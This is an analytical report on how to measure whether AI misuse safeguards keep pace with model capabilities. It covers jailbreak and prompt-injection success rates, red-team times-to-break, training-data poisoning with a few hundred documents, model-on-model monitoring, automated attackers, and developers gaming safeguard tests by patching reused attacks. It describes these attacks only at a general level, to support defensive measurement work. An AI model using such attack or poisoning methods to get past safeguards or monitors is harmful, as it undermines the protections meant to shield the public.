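There is evidence of improvement beyond AISI's two tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that attacks designed to produce harmful outputs have become more difficult. The success rate of prompt injection, in which attackers feed a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025.

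The attack success rate was still high at the end of that period. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published three months before the main report, put it at about half when attackers had ten attempts, which would be roughly 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. Part of the fall may also reflect differences between companies, since the five models named on the update's chart come from five developers.

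The best statement of the opposing case is *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. It argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Alignment here is broader than safeguards against misuse, and includes honesty and following the developer's rules. Barak lists resistance to attacks among the unsolved problems, and thinks current systems are far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. He calls the graphs "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions and contain no data.

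The most encouraging development Barak reports is that developers can use models to monitor other models, so alignment didn't stall when models outgrew reliable human supervision. OpenAI later reported a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which makes this less reassuring, although Barak had warned that the trend needed watching.

A shortfall is the easiest kind of lag to support with the available evidence. By the end of 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards on every system it had tested, and the models behind them could give real help. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote experimental protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol is far from making a weapon, so the result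 doesn't show how much harm to expect.

There is also no agreed standard for how much protection is enough. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to capabilities. Many don't state a threshold, so readers have to infer one from what the company promises to do. Two people could therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether safeguards fall short, because one will tolerate more risk.

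### Are safeguards improving more slowly?

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 report, Bengio makes the stronger claim that models' ability to help hackers has grown far faster than our ability to detect and block such use. His example is a hacking campaign in late 2025, allegedly run by a group backed by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's Claude Code. The campaign is good evidence that safeguards weren't strong enough, but a single event can't show how quickly they were improving.

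The published growth rates don't show whether defences lag behind capabilities. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks amounts to a 2.4-fold rise in six months, compared with a 42-fold rise in the time its experts needed to break a leading system. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that safeguards were improving far faster than capabilities, which almost nobody believes.

The two numbers measure different things, the length of a job that a model can do and the length of a search for a jailbreak, so comparing their growth rates doesn't show whether defences lag behind capabilities. The rate of capability growth also depends on which measure we choose. AISI found that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% in 2025, which is a doubling every nine or ten months. Success on expert-level tasks rose from zero, so we can't calculate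 a doubling time for it.

To compare the rates, we would need to know how much each affects the thing we care about, such as expected harm. For small changes:

growth in risk = α × growth in capability − β × growth in safeguards

α is the percentage by which risk rises when capability rises by 1%, and β is the percentage by which it falls when the time to break rises by 1%. Safeguards are lagging in rate if growing capability adds more risk than the growing time to break removes. AISI's figures amount to 1.3 doublings of task length and 5.4 doublings of the time to break, so safeguards kept pace if β was at least 24% of α. Nobody has measured α or β. The figures also come from different domains, since the 4.7-month doubling time for task length is for hacking and the 42-fold rise in the time to break is for biology. For biology, AISI's trends report compares models with PhD-level experts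 but gives no doubling time for capability.

Bengio and colleagues offer more direct evidence, writing that the cost of getting round safeguards may be falling relative to the cost of building them. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts, whatever the model's size. If that number stays fixed while companies train larger models, the attacker's relative cost falls. But this is sabotage during training, which is a different problem from jailbreaking a finished model, and the research doesn't compare attackers' and defenders' costs at two dates. The same update notes that few shared metrics exist for judging safeguards over time. That is a good reason to treat any claim about relative rates as a guess, including the claim that safeguards are improving faster.

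### The line depends on whose safeguards we plot

AISI warns that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it measures. The time experts needed to break safeguards differed widely between companies and between kinds of request, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, were broken as quickly as the least protected closed ones. A plot of the best-defended company's biology safeguards would show a steep line, while one of the weakest system would be nearly flat.

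Safeguards vary in strength partly because companies put different amounts of effort into building and testing them, and some reserve their best ones for certain models. Many of the extra monitors cover only one subject. Biology is also easier to defend than hacking in one respect. Fewer people have a harmless reason to ask dangerous questions about it, so a strict filter annoys fewer customers. Protection can be uneven even within one subject, and AISI found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak.

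An attacker who can use any model will care about the weakest one that can do the job:

attacker's time to break = shortest time to break among the models capable enough

Suppose three models are capable enough to help an attacker, and their safeguards take 10 minutes, one hour and seven hours to break. The developer of the best-defended model then improves its safeguards until they take 280 hours to break. The best time rises 40-fold and the average rises from under three hours to about 94, but an attacker can still break the weakest model in 10 minutes. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that, for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". FAR.AI's later estimates of the cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between leading models, which suggests that attackers can save a lot by choosing the model that is cheapest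 to jailbreak.

The line for the best safeguards still matters in some cases. If a task needs the most capable model in the world, an attacker has only one or two to choose from. Some people who misuse AI also don't compare models before choosing one. Someone who gets angry and asks the chatbot already open on their phone for help with something terrible will face only that chatbot's safeguards. For those people, average safeguard strength, weighted by how many people use each model, would be more informative than the weakest safeguards on any model.

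### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

If safeguards got stronger automatically as models became more capable, a lag would tend to close. AISI looked for such a link using attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of a selection of the competition's attacks. The R² was 0.097, so differences in science scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how often the attacks worked.

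The underlying paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports slightly more hopeful results. It found a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and vulnerability, so more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but there was no consistent pattern among individual models. GPT-4.5, for instance, was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Plotting vulnerability against release date gave a similar result.

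An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With 20 models, for example, the 95% confidence interval around that would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. There are other reasons for caution:

- The attacks came from a competition, and organisers who choose which ones to reuse also influence which models look weak.
- GPQA is only one test of capability, and a poor way to separate models that all score near the top.
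- The competition was about AI agents carrying out tasks, so its results may not apply to a chatbot behind several filters.
- The models came from companies that spend very different amounts on safeguards, which could hide a link that exists within each company.

AISI partly favours the last of these explanations, attributing the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. It adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the monitors around it. On this view, a lag largely reflects a company's budget and priorities, and the company could close it by spending more.

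A weak link between attack test results and capability is useful in one way, because it means the tests measure something separate. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found the opposite for many safety benchmarks, where scores rose closely with general capability and with the computing used for training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and a safeguard trend line built from such a benchmark would just repeat the capability trend.

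Later results are mixed. In the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026, larger models resisted attacks better than smaller ones on average. But the benchmark covered only eight models, and some attacks may have failed only because they confused the model or the judge. A better test would compare several generations of one company's models, using the same outer filters and attacking each model with equal effort.

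### When safeguards arrive, and how long they help

Whether safeguards arrive late depends on when we think the danger began. In biology, AISI first saw a model beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in mid-2024, and first saw models write feasible protocols late that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards during 2025, when their tests could no longer rule out that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic announced the earliest of these in May, about half a year after AISI first saw feasible protocols. The safeguards were therefore late if the danger began with those protocols, but on time if it began when the companies could no longer rule it out.

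Safeguards that are in place on time can be useful even if they eventually fail. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to exploit it in practice. Defenders can use that time to fix software, prepare hospitals or pass laws. The buffer ends when a jailbreak for the protected model spreads or when an equally capable model without working safeguards becomes available, whichever happens first.

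Open-weight models limit what the strongest safeguards can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

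Safeguards barely hindered this testing. The open models were also cheaper to use. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which didn't get as far.

If these gaps are typical, a safeguard on a closed model that holds for ten years delays attackers little longer than one that holds for seven months, because by then they can get the same capability elsewhere. However, with task lengths doubling every 4.7 months, attackers who use a model four to seven months behind the latest closed one are limited to tasks only about 36% to 55% as long.

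The gap could widen again. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and with a gap of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. The size of the gap also depends on the test. AISI's 2025 comparison of general ability put it at four months on an index of popular benchmarks and up to eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggested that the difference may arise because developers behind the frontier tune their models for the popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

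### From hours to expected damage

Comparing safeguards with capabilities requires a common unit. The most developed proposal is expected damage per year, from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included AISI researchers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguarded AI assistant keeps the expected harm from one kind of misuse below a chosen level.

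The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many each person has obtained after each hour of trying. Nobody loses an account in this test, but for each ban a tester would have received, the developer adds the time needed to replace an account to that tester's total. A separate team works out how long a replacement would take.

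An "uplift model" then turns those hours into risk. It starts with the people who might attempt the harm, whom Clymer and colleagues assume to be novices with less than $30,000:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage if one succeeds. The chance of success for someone who spends time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant and for a world with an unguarded one. Safeguards slow people down, so the curve for the guarded assistant is the unguarded curve with the red team's hours added:

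p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a person would make per hour without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting round the safeguards for all r requests. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten people a year attempt some harm that would cost $100 million. Five give up after 200 hours of work and five after 1,000. Each hour adds 0.0025 percentage points to a person's chance of success without AI, and 0.01 with an unguarded assistant. For simplicity, assume that each person has to find one universal jailbreak before a guarded assistant helps at all, and that anyone who would do better without the assistant doesn't use it.

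| Assistant | Time to break | Successful attempts per year | Uplift in damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.150 | – |
| First model | 10 minutes | 0.600 | $45.0 million |
| First model | 7 hours | 0.593 | $44.3 million |
| First model | 280 hours | 0.385 | $23.5 million |
| Second model, twice as helpful per hour | 280 hours | 0.745 | $59.5 million |

Increasing the time from 10 minutes to seven hours reduces the uplift by only 1.5%, because seven hours matters little to someone prepared to spend months. Increasing it another 40-fold, to 280 hours, cuts the uplift by almost half, because the less patient people give up on the assistant and the others lose more than a quarter of their time. So β, the effect of safeguards on risk, varies with the starting point, and the same proportional improvement can make almost no difference or a large one.

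The last row shows that safeguards can improve greatly and still fall behind. The first model's safeguards took seven hours to break and the second's took 280, or 40 times as long. The second model was only twice as helpful, yet the uplift rose by about a third. To keep the uplift level, the second model's safeguards would have had to last about 430 hours. With different numbers, a much smaller improvement would have been enough.

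Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, and say that some are false but that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them:

- Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
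- People make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant, and just spend longer on them.
- People want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because once one person posts a jailbreak online, others can do in minutes what would have taken them 280 hours. The fixed number of attempts is doubtful too, since more people might try if the assistant is more helpful. The red-team results also have to be a fair guide to real use, so the testers must be at least as skilled and motivated as the novices they stand in for, and the safeguards they attack must be no stronger than those customers encounter.

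Because a new jailbreak can appear at any time, the developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. The simulation assumes that the assistant then behaves as if it had never had safeguards, that a person's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they use, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when. A one-month deadline would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

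They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Very cautious parameters would cause repeated false alarms, which would burden companies for no benefit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several options, which include showing that an AI model isn't capable enough to be dangerous and making society better able to cope with misuse. To use even a rough version of the method, people who say that safeguards are lagging or catching up would have to state how many attackers they expect and how patient those attackers are.

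The developer's trend line should show total risk as well as uplift. Suppose an open-weight model as helpful as the first model in the table appears six months later. Attackers no longer need the guarded assistant, so about 0.6 attempts a year succeed whether or not the company offers it. If we count the open model as part of the existing risk, the uplift from the guarded assistant falls to zero. A chart of uplift alone would make the company's safeguards look perfect, even though total risk rose by more than half that month.

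## How could a comparable series be built?

AISI published the nearest thing to a common procedure in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people from getting access at all and those that keep the rest working over time.
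3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red teams or automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and ideally publish the reasoning, with redactions if necessary.

A developer that follows these steps can argue that one system is safe enough at one point in time. But the steps, as AISI summarises them, don't fix the testers' skill, their hours or the unit of the result, so two companies could follow all five and publish figures that aren't comparable. The fourth step makes comparison harder, because AISI advises developers to improve their techniques as they reassess. That is the right way to find weaknesses, but it means a change in the results could come from the testers or the safeguards. A comparable series could keep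 the five steps and add the missing controls.

### Anchor models

Exam boards face a similar problem when this year's pupils take a different exam from last year's. The usual solution, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains, is to include some of the same questions in both exams or have some people take both. These shared questions or people are called anchors. For safeguards, the anchor would be an old system, kept unchanged, that testers attack again each year.

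Suppose a red team breaks the best system of 2025 in two hours and keeps a frozen copy. By 2026 the team has better tools and another year of practice. It breaks the frozen copy in 30 minutes and the best new system in four hours.

| | Testers as they were in 2025 | Testers as they are in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen 2025 system | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| New 2026 system | 16 hours (estimated) | 4 hours |

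Going from two hours to four looks like a twofold gain. But the testers have become four times as fast, so the safeguards have improved eightfold:

corrected gain = (4 / 2) × (2 / 0.5) = 4 / 0.5 = 8

The two hours from 2025 cancel out, so the corrected gain depends only on two tests that the same people ran in the same year. A team could therefore start now with any old system that still runs unchanged, even if nobody timed an attack on it when it was new.

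The correction assumes that the testers' improvement helps them equally against both systems, but they may remember what worked on the frozen copy. If people who had never seen the frozen copy would need an hour to break it, the true gain is fourfold rather than eightfold. Each anchor should therefore go to testers who haven't attacked it before, and it would help to reserve a few systems each year that nobody attacks until later. Even then, testers may know of published jailbreaks for the old system.

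New techniques may also help more against weak safeguards than against strong ones, and a single anchor can't reveal this. Capability tests have had a similar problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven models on two versions of METR's task suite. The slope of the new horizons against the old ones, on logarithmic scales, was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). It would have been 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Instead, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

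Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, and recommends choosing them from across the range of scores. Expert testers can't attack that many systems every year, but attacking three to five, ranging from barely protected to well protected, would at least reveal a large departure.

An anchor also becomes less useful as testers get faster at breaking it. Once they need only five minutes, small delays affect the measured time more than any change in their skill does. The programme should add a newer anchor before that happens and test both for a year or two, so that it can link their results.

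### Keeping an old system running

Companies patch their hosted models and eventually retire them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page warns that preview models may disappear with as little as two weeks' notice, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has committed to preserving its models' weights, but it lists the loss of research comparing past and modern models as one downside of retirement.

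An anchor needs more than preserved weights, because much of the protection is outside the model. The developer would also have to store the filters, their thresholds, the system prompt and the rules for banning accounts, and make sure no later update changed them. It could run this package on its own servers and give approved testers a private connection, so the weights would never leave the company and the public couldn't use the unpatched system. An independent auditor would need to check occasionally that the stored system hadn't changed. If the developer committed to doing this for five years, that would be enough to start a series.

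An open-weight model with a published filter is a cheaper anchor, and no company can withdraw it. It is probably less well protected than the best closed systems, so it would cover only the lower part of the range of safeguard strength.

The grader needs a fixed reference point too, since a company can update the model that marks the answers. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of answers that people have labelled and has the current grader mark them again at regular intervals. These answers never change, so any shift in their scores beyond chance variation must come from the grader. In tests on ordinary answer quality, not jailbreaks, the method detected a switch to another grading model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system being graded. A common alternative, repeating a standard significance test on recent scores, gave false alarms in 75% of runs where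 nothing had changed.

### Two attackers, two lines

The example with the frozen copy gives two trend lines. Against an attacker who stays as skilled as in 2025, the time needed to break the safeguards rises from two hours to 16. Against the best attacker of each year, it rises from two hours to four. The first line tracks the defences, the second tracks the public's exposure, and the gap between them shows how much attackers have improved. A programme should publish both, because otherwise a company can quote only the eightfold gain and its critics only the twofold one.

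Unlike a human expert, an automated attacker can be kept at its 2025 skill level. It can also start each run with no memory of the last one, and it is cheap enough to use on dozens of anchors. But every part of it has to be frozen. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that runs mostly on an open-weight model on the researchers' own machines, but uses Gemini 3 Pro to write its plans. Google could change or retire Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone who wanted a permanent instrument would have to replace that model.

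A frozen attacker also becomes less useful as its targets become more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with up to 25 attempts per harmful request. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The median trend across targets was:

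logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, the formula predicts these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

If this trend holds, a frozen attacker's success could fall almost to zero as models became more capable, even if companies put no more effort into safeguards. But other factors also affect resistance. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues think may be due to Meta's safety training. AISI also found almost no link between capability and resistance in its competition, where people devised the attacks.

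In practice, evaluators can freeze a stronger attacker every year or so and run it on both the old anchors and the new systems. The overlapping results show how successive attackers compare, so the second can continue the series when the first stops succeeding.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They represented a human by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, a crude stand-in for someone who learns from each attempt. In 2026 AISI's experts, with a lot of inside access, were still breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The best-attacker line should therefore use human experts for now, along with any automated tools they find useful that year.

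For tests that use a list of requests, there is a way to add harder ones without starting a new series. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, gave every test item to nine reference models, 40 times each, to work out its difficulty. The chance that a model passes an item is then:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

θ is the model's ability and β is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. If a new model is too strong for the existing items, software finds harder ones and uses the nine reference models to place them on the scale. One of the scales measures refusal of harmful requests, and another measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless ones. The method can be extended only while the reference models remain available, so they need the same protection from retirement as other anchors. It also assumes that an item which is harder for one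 model is harder for all, which fails if a developer has patched that particular item.

### What each test should report

Every tester should have the same effort limit, such as 40 hours, and work without seeing the others' notes. Suppose ten people attack a system. Six break it, after 3, 6, 10, 15, 22 and 35 hours, and four reach the limit without success. A survival curve plots the share who haven't yet broken it, which falls to 50% at 22 hours and ends at 40%. We can summarise the curve by the average time spent, counting those who failed as 40 hours:

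restricted mean = (3 + 6 + 10 + 15 + 22 + 35 + 4 × 40) / 10 = 25.1 hours

This handles censored results fairly because the limit is the same for every system. The curve should come with a margin of error, which is wide here, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69% for the 40% who failed. Talokar and colleagues analyse their automated attacks in much the same way, but they count attack plans instead of hours and stop after ten.

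If safeguards become so strong that almost nobody succeeds in 40 hours, the programme can extend the limit to 200 hours and still report the result at 40 hours. Testers with more time might begin differently, but this disrupts the series much less than a new set of attacks does.

The number of testers matters a great deal. Like earlier calculations, the next table assumes that each tester has a constant chance of success per hour and that everyone eventually succeeds.

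| Testers per system | 95% confidence interval for a measured eightfold gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 312 |
| 5 | 2.2 to 30 |
| 10 | 3.2 to 20 |
| 20 | 4.3 to 15 |

Ten testers is a reasonable compromise, enough to show that there was a gain but not to measure its size precisely. If the testers share ideas, their results provide about as much evidence as a smaller number of independent testers would, closer to one than to ten.

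Programmes should also count hours in the same way. In Anthropic's first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers divided time into short intervals and counted a person as working in any interval in which they sent a query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey, though they noted that these reports may be too high. A series could use this rule or another, but it should apply the same one to the logs every year.

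Testers should attack the product that customers get. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the version a company gives testers before launch can differ meaningfully from the one it releases. Testing one month after release would avoid this problem, and testing again at six months would show how well the safeguards still worked. Testers should also use whichever setting is easiest to break, since an attacker can choose it. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, yet they first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other models at higher levels.

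Each domain and each company needs its own trend line, since Grok's safeguards improved in biology while staying weak elsewhere. The models must also face the same attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one of three models faced only two of the four families of attack, so a fair comparison covers only those two. In that comparison, attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, which shows that a company's safeguards can weaken from one model to the next.

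The programme should report, beside every score, the share of harmless requests that the same version of the system blocked. Maple and colleagues note that a developer can make a model resist attacks by training it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. The harmless set should therefore include some requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

### Secrecy, gaming and cost

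Publishing the attacks would help people misuse the models, but keeping them secret makes the results hard to check. MLCommons sensibly publishes its scoring rules and the grader's error rates, and reserves the attacks, answers and human labels for authorised auditors. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks. A series that governments rely on should also have a reviewer with no stake in the programme.

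Developers can see the attacks in even a secret test, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the company to train on them, but it would be difficult to enforce. Such training is easier to detect than to prevent. MLCommons's general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official one. A safeguards series could also divide its attacks, reusing half each year and replacing the other half with new ones of matched strength on the anchors. If a company's new model does much better on the reused half than on the new half, the company has probably patched those attacks without making its safeguards stronger in general. The best-attacker line is harder to game, since the testers keep inventing attacks.

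Testers should still report serious jailbreaks immediately, because withholding them to preserve the test would leave the public exposed. Developers can patch the live product without affecting the series, as long as they leave the frozen copy unchanged.

The cost is substantial but not prohibitive. Suppose ten testers attack eight systems, one from each of five companies plus three anchors, in two domains. If each tester spends up to 40 hours a year on each system in each domain, the total is at most 6,400 hours a year, or $3.2 million at $500 an hour. Some parts need less frequent testing. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring only once, for a given set of identity checks, how long it takes to replace a banned account.

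Skilled people may be scarcer than money, particularly if the work requires people who have not attacked the anchors before. Automated screening could help decide which models they should test. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used results from models already tested to predict which others were easy to jailbreak. Across 82 models from 24 providers, this took about 98% fewer queries than full testing and identified the vulnerable models with high accuracy. It would presumably work less well on a model with a new kind of safeguard, where experts are most useful.

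More funding wouldn't solve the shortage of models. Suppose one company releases a model every six months for three years, and ten testers attack each of the seven models alongside an anchor. Chance variation in the testing alone would leave the growth rate uncertain by about half a doubling per year in either direction. If the models also typically differed from the trend by a factor of two, the uncertainty would be about 0.9 doublings per year, and the results could barely distinguish a safeguard whose strength doubled every year from one that never improved. For the first few years, the programme should publish each system's ratio to the anchors and leave out the doubling time.

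### Who could run it

AISI is best placed to run the best-attacker line, because it already records how long experts take to break safeguards and companies give it unusual access. It would need to test on a fixed schedule, publish the hours taken in every test, and name the systems or at least give each one a permanent code.

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to a fixed-attacker line, and FAR.AI numbers the versions of its standard. The leaderboard's separate results for random and expert-guided attacks look like the two lines proposed here, but neither set of attacks adapts to the target. MLCommons has the best arrangements for keeping attacks private, although its latest benchmark covers only open-weight models and single messages. Gray Swan's tracker already compares several companies' newest models. Developers would have to host the anchors, but they shouldn't choose the attacks or grade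 the answers, because they benefit from good results.

No single organisation should supply the whole series. Of the 71 capability and impact measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR, so any bias in METR's methods would affect most of the record. Measurements of how long experts take to break a safeguard come even more heavily from AISI. A second team, perhaps at CAISI, should attack some of the same anchors each year under the same rules. If one team took three times as long as the other on average, part of any trend could come from who did the testing.
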